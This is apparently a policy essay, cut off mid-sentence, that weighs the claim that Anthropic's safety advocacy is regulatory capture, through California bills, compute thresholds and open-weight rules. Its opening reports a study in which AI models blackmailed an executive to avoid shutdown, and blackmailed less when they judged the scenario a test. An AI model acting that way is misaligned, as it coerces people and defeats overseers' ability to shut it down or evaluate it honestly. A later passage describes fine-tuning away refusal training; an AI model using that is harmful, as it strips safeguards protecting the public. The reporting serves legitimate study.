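Sacks's example of fear as marketing was an experiment in which Claude blackmailed a fictional executive. Anthropic first reported the behaviour in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. A month later, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025) extended the test to 16 models from Anthropic and its competitors.

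Each model controlled an email account at an invented company and was given a goal to pursue there. It could read company emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. It could also send messages without anyone's approval. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%.

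Lynch and colleagues also varied the set-up to find the cause of the behaviour. A threat of replacement could lead to blackmail even when the company's goals matched the model's. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, the models behaved safely. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made blackmail less common but did not stop it. In another version, the researchers asked Claude to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in about 7% of those where it concluded it was a test.

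The strongest point in Sacks's favour comes from Lynch and colleagues, who report that they adjusted the scenario until blackmail became Claude Opus 4's usual response and deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced. The 96% is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude blackmails anyone, and a headline that implies otherwise is misleading. Anthropic said it had seen no case of this in real use.

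An artificial experiment can still be informative, as car crash tests are. This one tested whether a model with no instruction to do harm would choose blackmail if it had a motive and an opportunity. Models that several companies had trained separately did so.

The study is odd as marketing, because Anthropic sells Claude to businesses as an assistant that can read and send email, and the study found that Claude did at least as badly as its competitors. Stories about dangerous models may still make the models seem powerful, and publishing such results may make Anthropic look like the responsible company. Customer surveys or internal plans for publicising the results could help show whether the study served as marketing, but Sacks's example includes neither.

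### Anthropic's reply and the advocates' reply

Clark called the October attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect startups, could help the whole industry. He compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine, and warned that without modest rules now, AI might get reactive, restrictive rules like those nuclear power got. Gizmodo reported that he also told Sacks on X that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation.

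Amodei (2025) replied a week after the post, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53, the California disclosure law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. The company had also long preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. It had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws only because the ban offered no federal rules in their place, and the Senate had rejected that ban 99 to 1.

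He also argued that Anthropic had no reason to hurt startups, since tens of thousands of them are its customers. But that reasoning only applies to startups that bring Anthropic money by building on Claude, such as one that makes a legal assistant. Anthropic could still want no startups that train rivals to Claude, since they would take revenue away from it. The exemption is a better answer because it covers both kinds of startup.

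Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks replied that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks denied targeting Anthropic, saying that the White House had just approved Claude for government use and that it was the company that had presented itself as Trump's foe.

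Safety advocates outside Anthropic, who had no AI product to protect, complained instead that the White House and OpenAI had both questioned their motives within a few days. OpenAI had sent subpoenas to several small non-profits as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, including Encode, which helped draft SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate critics and imply that Musk was behind them all, The Decoder reported. He said Musk had never funded Encode or even spoken to it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another recipient, wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. He said Encode had supported Musk's side in the case without fully disclosing its funding,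 which raised "legitimate questions".

Sacks suspected one billionaire, Moskovitz, and OpenAI suspected another, Musk. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called the idea that safety talk is merely a commercial tactic "a convenient line" for those who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

### SB 1047: the bill most incumbents opposed

Two California bills test this charge better than anyone's posts do, because companies had to take positions on specific text. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors.

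The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and another advocacy group sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, supported it. So did Musk, who runs xAI and later publicly took Sacks's side in the argument with Hoffman. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator. OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Sacks now makes a similar argument.

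Anthropic took a position in between, offering in a July 2024 letter to support the bill if legislators amended it. It mainly wanted the state to punish companies whose bad safety practices led to a catastrophe, instead of enforcing detailed requirements beforehand. It also wanted the bill to drop the new regulator it proposed. Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's requests in August, along with changes that others had sought.

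| | Before the August 2024 amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties before any harm | The attorney general could seek them for violations | Only if there was an imminent threat to public safety |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements to the state | Possible criminal liability for perjury | Civil liability only |
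| Companies that modify another developer's model | No minimum spending | Covered only if they spent at least $10 million |

Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that Anthropic was not certain and still had concerns. Legislators passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, and could therefore give the public a false sense of security.

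This history is hard to reconcile with the claim that large AI companies promote safety rules to keep competitors out. Most of the companies that SB 1047 would supposedly have protected from competition worked against it. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement and no dedicated regulator. These changes would have lowered costs for every developer the bill covered, including Anthropic's rivals, and the last change in the table mostly helped smaller firms.

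The amendments fit better with a different theory, that a company uses its influence to make rules lighter for itself. Some safety advocates accuse Anthropic of this, and a few say it tried to kill the bill. Its defenders reply that it was trying to turn a strong bill that had no chance of becoming law into a weaker one that did. The public letters fit both accounts, and Newsom vetoed even the weaker version. Neither account matches Sacks's, in which Anthropic pushes for burdensome rules that its competitors cannot afford.

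### SB 53: the bill Anthropic endorsed

After his veto, Newsom set up a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models, according to *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the group's work. The committee recorded a Senate vote of 37 to 0, but the Senate voted in May 2025, when the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Wiener didn't add the duty to publish safety practices until July.

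Legislators then weakened the bill before passing it. On 5 September they removed a requirement for independent audits. The San Francisco Public Press reported that another late change turned the law "from an early warning system into an exercise in post-disaster documentation", and that New York later copied the same 12 lines into its own AI safety law. It said the changes in both states came during a lobbying campaign that California technology interests paid for. The phrase "post-disaster documentation" is slightly too harsh. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm, but developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, even if nobody has been hurt. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also attributed the weakening to the industry's lobbying.

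Anthropic was the only major AI developer to endorse SB 53, which it did on 8 September, three days after the audit requirement was removed from the bill. Calvin said that OpenAI had written to Newsom in an attempt to "gut" the bill by exempting companies that work with the federal government on testing. OpenAI described its request as a way to avoid duplicate rules, and after the bill passed, the company said it could "live with it". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

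SB 53 is the best case for Sacks's theory, because Anthropic asked for a law and got it. Anthropic had published its own safety policy since 2023, so a duty to publish one added little expense. That fits the suspicion of the former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had also published such policies, and the revenue exemption spared the small companies that had not. It is hard to name a competitor that the law was likely to push out. Independent audits would have been a much larger fixed cost and so a better barrier to competitors, but Anthropic endorsed the bill without them.

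Sacks was wrong to say that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the states' activity. Advocacy groups and a state senator started both bills. Anthropic asked for changes to the first and endorsed the second in the last week of the legislative session. Legislators in all fifty states considered AI bills in 2025, many of them on faked images, automated hiring and other matters in which Anthropic had no special role.

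Amodei gave his own history of the two bills in a December 2026 post and wrote that critics apply the idea of capture to AI in "basically nonsensical ways". He runs the company whose motives are in dispute, so the letters and amendments from the time are better evidence. They support him on these two bills more than they support Sacks. But "nonsensical" goes too far as a general verdict, because an AI company could still ask for a standard that it already meets and its rivals do not.

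### How to tell a sincere warning from a strategic one

Anthropic's leaders could believe every warning they give and also know that the warnings help the company. Evidence about their motives is therefore useful only if it is more likely under sincere concern than under self-interest, or the reverse. Most of what the two sides cite is about equally likely under both.

Palihapitiya's remark about fundraising is a good example. Anthropic announced funding rounds in March and September 2025. If any warning within a month of either announcement counts as suspicious, the suspicious periods cover a third of the year, and a company that issues warnings most months will issue some in those periods by coincidence. The jobs forecast that prompted the podcast discussion came almost exactly halfway between the two rounds.

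In 2016, when OpenAI had no commercial product and Anthropic did not exist, Clark and Amodei were already writing about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. They can hardly have invented the concern to protect a market position they acquired years later. They may have learned to use it for that purpose since, and their early work on badly chosen goals does not show that every later forecast about jobs or weapons is sound.

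People with nothing to sell also give the same warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio works at a university. Sacks answers that money from effective altruists has shaped the wider discussion. That may be true of some organisations, but it doesn't explain the warnings of researchers whose reputations and incomes never depended on that money.

In August 2026, another critic of Amodei complained that his pessimism was turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres, Fortune reported. If so, his warnings are hurting a business that badly needs data centres. Anthropic also gave up goodwill in the White House, which buys its products. SB 53 is not much of a reward for these losses, though a cynical company might accept them in return for a law that shut out its rivals. Amodei's own example of a sacrifice, Anthropic's refusal to sell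 to companies under Chinese control, is weaker evidence because he also wants to slow down Chinese developers, who compete with him.

Anthropic's record is mixed where safety and profit have favoured different choices. It asked California to soften SB 1047, and in October 2026 Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, saw a leaked draft of the company's federal bill as "business interests winning out". Both episodes count against the idea that Anthropic thinks only of safety, but neither shows an attempt to keep new developers out. Sacks has relied on public statements, family ties and the hiring of former officials to support that claim.

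### Whether the warnings are true

The dispute over Anthropic's sincerity does not settle whether AI is dangerous, and it had little to do with why the administration's views began to shift. Platformer, whose columnist is engaged to an Anthropic employee, reported that a new frontier model had made Trump officials reconsider their belief that fears about AI were overblown. Sacks himself compared Anthropic's Mythos model to a cyber weapon. Outsiders can test what a model does to computer systems, so he could reach that conclusion without trusting Amodei.

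The forecasts are harder to check. No test available in 2025 could establish how many entry-level jobs AI would eliminate by 2030, and anyone who gives a number deserves some of the scepticism that Sacks expressed. The blackmail study can be checked only in part. Other researchers can repeat the experiment, but they cannot tell from it how a future model will behave in a real company.

Legislators have to decide whether to regulate AI before they have strong evidence. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts under Bengio, warns that rules based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI's abilities jump suddenly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this warning. A disclosure law addresses this dilemma with a fairly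 small burden, as long as it covers the developers who create the risk and exempts the others.

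## Whether compute thresholds would catch small developers

A safety law can spare small developers only if it correctly identifies the large ones, and most proposals try to do that partly with a compute threshold. On 17 October 2026, the day after Politico reported on Anthropic's draft federal bill, Sacks attacked the bill's threshold in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups, according to the text reproduced by 24/7 Wall St. On 30 November, after Amodei's appeal to Congress, he returned to the subject, arguing that a threshold a hundred times below today's leading models would impose costs on smaller firms and even independent developers, EconoTimes reported.

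He is right that 10²⁵ FLOP no longer marks the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed it in early 2023. But whether a law with that threshold would reach small companies depends on how much a training run of that size costs and what other conditions a company must meet to be covered.

### What it costs to reach 10²⁵

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with the formula

*C* = 6*ND*,

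where *C* is the number of FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the threshold.

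Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* counts only those. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model Sacks often cites, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token. Its developer, Moonshot, trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens in two stages. That comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so one of the best-known open-weight models of early 2026 was below the threshold, at least before any reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward).

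The cost of a training run depends on the speed and rental price of the chips. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum for Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size Sacks gives for today's leading models, would cost about $1.4 billion.

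These assumptions are realistic for the H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU hours on a variant of that chip, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3. At the same price per FLOP, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $17 million.

Newer chips bring the price down. Nvidia's B200 has a theoretical maximum of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much of training. The table is based on the assumption that developers achieve 35% to 40% of the maximum and rent each B200 for $4 an hour. The results are rough because rents vary a lot and rise when chips are scarce.

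| Chip and number format | Useful FLOP per second | Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP | Cost of 10²⁶ | Cost of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, $2 an hour | 4 × 10¹⁴ | $14 million | $140 million | $1.4 billion |
| B200, 16-bit, $4 an hour | 9 × 10¹⁴ | $12 million | $120 million | $1.2 billion |
| B200, 8-bit, $4 an hour | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | $7 million | $69 million | $690 million |

At the lowest of these prices, a company could cross the 10²⁵ threshold with a thousand rented chips in a little over ten weeks. It would also have to pay for salaries, data and failed experiments, which DeepSeek's figure excluded and which can easily exceed the cost of the final run. Still, a startup that has had one good funding round could afford $7 million.

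A training run of 10²⁵ operations will probably become cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, has estimated that the computing performance a dollar buys improves by about 30% a year. If that continues, a run that costs $7 million now will cost about $1.9 million in five years and about $500,000 in ten. A fixed threshold would therefore gradually reach developers with less money. So Sacks's claim that thresholds would "eventually" catch small developers is fair for a law whose only test is a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

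### What else the laws require

Few laws are like that. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that American bills often combine a high threshold for training compute with a test of computing cost or company revenue. California's SB 53 does this, and the final version of New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. The leading federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Anthropic (2026) had published a set of proposals, its Advanced AI Framework, a month earlier and then based its draft bill on them.

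| Law or proposal | Training computation | Test of company size | Who can change the threshold | Does later training count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | European Commission | Yes, with a separate rule for companies that modify another's model |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the main duties | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Yes |
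| RAISE Act (New York) | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the main duties | Legislature | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Over 10²⁶ | None for basic duties; two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | A Commerce Department official, who can only raise it | Yes |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | An agency would review the criteria at least yearly | Not specified |

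Sacks's criticism fits the EU's AI Act best. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", whatever the size of its developer. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but making its case to the European Commission takes time and legal work.

Anthropic's framework uses the same compute threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, but its reach is much narrower because a company must also meet a financial criterion. A startup with $20 million in revenue and a research budget of $50 million could train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold, and have no obligations under the framework.

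Sacks, however, was attacking the draft bill, not the framework. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said that the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language but leaves out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law. The bill very probably pairs 10²⁵ with a size test, but the evidence is indirect because neither statement quotes the clause that defines a covered developer.

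Neither of Sacks's statements mentions company size in the parts that press reports quote. If the bill contains the size test, he is wrong about independent developers and nearly all startups. To support his claim, he would need to show that the bill lacks the test or sets the threshold too low.

### The companies in between

Sacks's claim is stronger if it is about companies that earn a lot of money without being at the frontier. A training run that costs between $7 million and $14 million is at most 3% of $500 million, so almost any company that meets Anthropic's revenue test could afford to cross its compute threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will exclude fewer of these companies, and the revenue test would decide nearly every case. Established software companies that sell AI products and train their own models could then face rules meant for OpenAI and Anthropic. "Most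 of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration if it means the number of companies, but less of an exaggeration if it means the companies that employ most of Silicon Valley's workers.

Cursor, the coding company that Sacks cites as an example of an American firm building on Kimi, may be one of the first. It announced annualized revenue of over $1 billion in November 2025, so it would meet the revenue test. By the estimate above, Kimi K2.5 is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP short of the threshold. If the law added Moonshot's computation to Cursor's, Cursor would become a covered developer by using about that much in further training. If only Cursor's own training counted, it would have to use about two and a half times as much computation.

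Anthropic has faced this objection. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state and local governments, told WIRED, "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold," referring to the $500 million revenue line. WIRED replied that a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital, so a handful of promising startups arguably could meet it. Cursor, with a billion dollars in revenue, suggests that WIRED is right. But a company that size can hire a compliance department, and it is much larger than the independent developers Sacks described in November.

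The FRONTIER Act could reach much younger companies, even though its compute threshold is ten times higher. It has three tiers:

- A "frontier developer" is any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It has to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents.
- A "large" frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
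- A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, and needs a licensed outside body to assess it as well.

Averaged over three years, the "large" tier begins at about $17 million in yearly revenue and $333 million in yearly AI spending. A laboratory near those thresholds would get most of its money from investors, not customers. If it earned $20 million a year, spent $400 million on AI, and trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would need an annual audit under the FRONTIER Act but would be exempt under Anthropic's framework. Someone who compared only the two proposals' FLOP thresholds would expect the opposite. Sacks also considered only FLOP when he compared Anthropic's threshold with today's models.

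The spending test is meant to catch laboratories that a revenue test would miss. Obernolte's discussion draft of June 2026 used a revenue threshold, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, so a laboratory with plenty of capital and no product could have trained the most powerful model in the world without meeting it. The bill that followed only partly closes this gap, because its upper tiers require revenue *and* spending. A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year and had no revenue would still have only the basic duties. Anthropic's framework, which requires revenue *or* spending, would cover it fully.

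Amodei describes SB 53 as exempting companies under $500 million in annual revenue, which is true of the law's main duty, to publish and follow a safety framework. But a smaller company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP still has to publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Such a training run costs around $100 million, so few small companies will do one soon.

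### When a startup inherits someone else's computation

That protection depends on the company paying for the computation itself. A startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model (trains it a little further for a particular purpose) may spend a few thousand dollars on a model that cost someone else $100 million to create.

The FRONTIER Act counts computing "for the original training run and for any subsequent fine-tuning", and SB 53 has almost the same wording. Neither text makes clear whether the original run must be the developer's own. On one reading, the passage stops a large developer from splitting a training run into pieces that each stay under 10²⁶. On another, a ten-person startup that adapts an open model above the threshold has produced a frontier model and is therefore a frontier developer. The bill also requires that the company "has trained, or initiated the training of" such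 a model, but a lawyer could use that wording to support either reading.

The size tests limit the harm, since such a startup would owe only the basic duties, but even these could deter a company with no lawyer. If legislators want to protect startups, this ambiguity probably deserves more attention than the choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and it is easier to fix. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer one solution. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost at least $20 million at the prices above.

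Congress could also state that only the computation a company performs or buys counts towards the threshold. A company that bought a nearly finished model and completed it would then be exempt, so the rule would need a provision against deliberately splitting training between companies to avoid the threshold. A minimum spending level, like the $10 million in the amended SB 1047, would also protect small companies.

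### How many developers each rule covers

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from roughly a dozen developers. The number is certainly higher now. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. The number of developers would be much smaller, because one large company can release several models in a year. The forecast still supports Sacks on the trend, since a fixed threshold that covered a handful of models when the EU chose it could cover hundreds within five years.

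Thresholds that include a size test cover fewer developers, and the number grows more slowly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the thresholds in Anthropic's framework capture only a few developers. The developers most likely to fall under the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act would probably cover about five companies, mostly the same ones.

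If that is right, the heaviest duties in every American proposal would fall on Sacks's alleged beneficiaries and hardly anyone else.

### What compliance might cost

Sacks's argument is about cost, but EconoTimes reports no figure from him, and there seems to be no published estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or either federal proposal would cost a developer. The nearest estimate is from a 2021 study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues. It covers another part of the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a quality management system. They estimated that a company without one would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set it up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

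The dispute that followed resembles the one about Anthropic's bill. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Renda and colleagues objected that many companies already have a quality management system and would not have to pay for it again. Both could be right about different companies. Young companies are less likely to have such a system, so an average cost is a poor guide to what startups would pay.

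Frontier duties are heavier. Anthropic's framework would require, among other things, a risk report every six months, an independent evaluation and a security programme that can withstand both insiders and outside attackers. Suppose a company needs ten more specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads, and pays an evaluator $1 million, for a total of $5 million a year. That would be 1% of AI revenue for the smallest company that meets the framework's revenue test, and at most 0.5% of the research budget for a company that qualifies by its spending. Security could cost far more than the reports, but a company with a billion-dollar research budget already has a strong reason to protect its models from theft.

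For a developer at the lower edge of the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier, the same $5 million audit cost would be 30% of $17 million in yearly revenue, but only 1.5% of $333 million in yearly AI spending. The share of spending is more informative for a laboratory that relies on investors' money. But the audit could become a problem if investors cut their funding, because the company would have to reduce its research while the audit still cost the same.

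The same fine can also hurt a small company more than a large one. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the June discussion draft allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day. Google could pay that for years, but a startup might not survive a month of it. Anthropic proposes penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue, which is better for small developers. A company trying to burden its smaller rivals would be unlikely to propose this.

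### Whether computation is the right measure

Venture capitalists made an early form of Sacks's argument during the debate over SB 1047. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz said on the firm's website that a fixed FLOP count was "completely flawed". Midha argued that computing was getting cheaper and algorithms more efficient, so models trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP would soon match the abilities of a model trained with 10²⁶. The threshold would then quickly cover many more models and hurt startups, Midha concluded.

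Cheaper computing does push more developers over a fixed threshold, but more efficient algorithms have the opposite effect, because a developer that needs less computation for the same result can stay below it. If the threshold is meant to catch dangerous models, efficiency gains make it too lenient. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate it falls by a factor of more than 20 in three years, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today may match one that needed over 10²⁶ in 2023.

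The interviewer in the same conversation claimed that Apple's Macintosh G4, a home computer from the 1990s, had enough computing power for the bill to treat it as a national security threat. The interviewer confused speed with the total amount of computation. The G4 performed about a billion operations per second and would have needed some three billion years to reach 10²⁶ operations. American export rules, however, did once restrict computers above a certain speed. Within a few years, consumer machines like the G4 had made that limit absurd by exceeding it, and the government used its power to raise it.

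LawAI, a legal research institute, recommended a power to update compute thresholds when it commented on the draft report of California's expert group, whose final report shaped SB 53. It warned that thresholds could turn out to cover models that need no special attention, miss models that deserve it, or both. Models below the threshold might deserve attention because of better algorithms, distillation (training a small model on a large one's answers), or gains from computing for longer when answering a question. LawAI noted that the final version of SB 1047 largely lacked a way to update its thresholds, and predicted that legislators would leave such mechanisms out again unless someone championed them.

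The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce official in charge to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account better algorithms and hardware, training costs, and inflation. The official can only raise them. This answers Sacks's worry about startups almost completely, provided the official acts in time. The official may decide that no change is needed, and any change takes effect at least 180 days after publication. Safety advocates have more reason to complain. If a new method let someone train a dangerous model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the official could not lower the threshold to cover it, and Congress would have to pass another law.

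Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year and allows changes in either direction. It also says that the computation needed to train dangerous models may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense. The leaked bill may be less flexible. Hashim called it "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the bill's compute threshold is equally hard to change, Sacks's warning about the long run applies more strongly to the bill than to the framework.

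A threshold could also rise automatically as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected it to capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep growing. Such a rule would give Sacks a law limited to true frontier companies. With leading models at 10²⁷, the threshold would now be 10²⁶, and a company could fall out of the law because its competitors had trained something bigger. That is sensible if the main danger comes from abilities no earlier model had, but reckless if a model that can help make a biological weapon stays dangerous after better ones appear.

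The two federal proposals of June 2026 set compute thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, with 10²⁵ FLOP in Anthropic's framework and 10²⁶ in Obernolte's discussion draft. The difference matters less to small developers than it seems to, because of the size tests. Both numbers are guesses about where danger begins. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had proposed relying less on such guesses. It argued that the trigger should be a trait of the company, such as its total yearly spending on AI research or computing, and that the rules should cover how the company works as well as its individual models. A small developer could then train any model it could afford without counting FLOP. Such rules would directly answer Sacks's complaint that laws meant for giants reach everyone else.

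A compute threshold would miss a small company that makes a dangerous model cheaply. This was a minor worry when only the largest companies could build such models, but it grows as the price of building them falls, the same trend that makes Sacks fear a fixed threshold. A capability test would catch the small company, but it is the most expensive option for honest startups, because they would have to test their models thoroughly to find out whether the law applies. The cheapest arrangement for small companies is probably to require capability tests only above a compute threshold, with some power to test a particular model below the threshold when there is evidence that it is dangerous.

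## What safety rules would mean for open-weight models

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is useful only if its developer can act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter, suspend a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do these things until it publishes the weights, but very little afterwards. Sacks fears that laws written for companies that host their own models will make open-weight development unworkable, which would suit Anthropic and OpenAI because they mostly sell access to models they host.

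### Four duties that assume control

A law might require a developer to be able to shut its model down, as SB 1047 would have done. Anthropic can shut down Claude because every authorised copy runs on machines that it or its cloud partners control. Moonshot can close its own Kimi service, take down the download page and ask cloud companies to stop hosting the model, but it can't stop people who already have the files from running them, even offline. The amended SB 1047 limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. This made it easy for developers of open-weight models to comply, but the duty no longer covered the copies most likely to cause trouble.

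Monitoring is difficult for the same reason. A company that hosts its model can see each request, so it can notice that a customer has spent a week asking for help to break into a hospital's network. An open developer sees only the traffic on its own service. It can publish a filter that screens requests, but others may not install it. Many businesses use open models through specialist hosts, and a law could require those hosts to watch for abuse, but it would not cover a criminal who runs the model on a private server. Incident reporting is more manageable because SB 53's deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, although an open developer may first learn of one from the news.

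The hardest duty to meet is preventing users from removing safeguards. Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples of refusals. Someone who has the weights can undo this by training the model a little further on examples of compliance. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to the largest chat model in Meta's Llama 2 family, using one graphics processor and less than $200. The modified model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests. Developers of closed models also rely on filters outside the model, but someone who runs open weights privately can leave such filters out.

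A developer has better options before release. In their 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models had not learned the material, so training them to stop refusing would not reveal it. The filtering also held up better than earlier safeguards through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biological-threat text. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and they were very small by current standards.

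The last duty, answering for modified versions, is awkward in cases like Cursor's coding model, Composer 2. Moonshot trained the base model, Kimi K2.5, and Cursor trained it further on a large body of code and then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. If Composer 2 helped someone attack a bank, either company's training might be the cause. Moonshot can publish documentation, warn of known weaknesses and attach licence terms, but it cannot inspect modifications it doesn't know about. SB 1047 would have left the original developer with a duty of reasonable care for modified versions unless the other company spent at least $10 million on the changes, so the duty could have covered thousands of cheaper modifications. But reasonable care does not mean preventing every misuse. A developer can foresee that somebody will remove the model's refusals, so it can remove them itself before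 release and test the resulting model.

So a developer can meet two of the four duties, shutdown and monitoring, only for the copies it hosts. It has to do nearly all the work on the other two before it publishes the model. Sacks is right that a law that ignored this would effectively ban large open models.

### Open models as a limit on prices

In July 2026 Sacks wrote on X that leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. There is a sound economic reason why they might. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) explains that any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, so hosts compete and push its price towards the cost of computing.

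That price also limits what a closed provider can charge. Suppose an open model does a task for *c* dollars, and a customer would pay *v* dollars more for a closed model's better work. The closed provider can then charge at most

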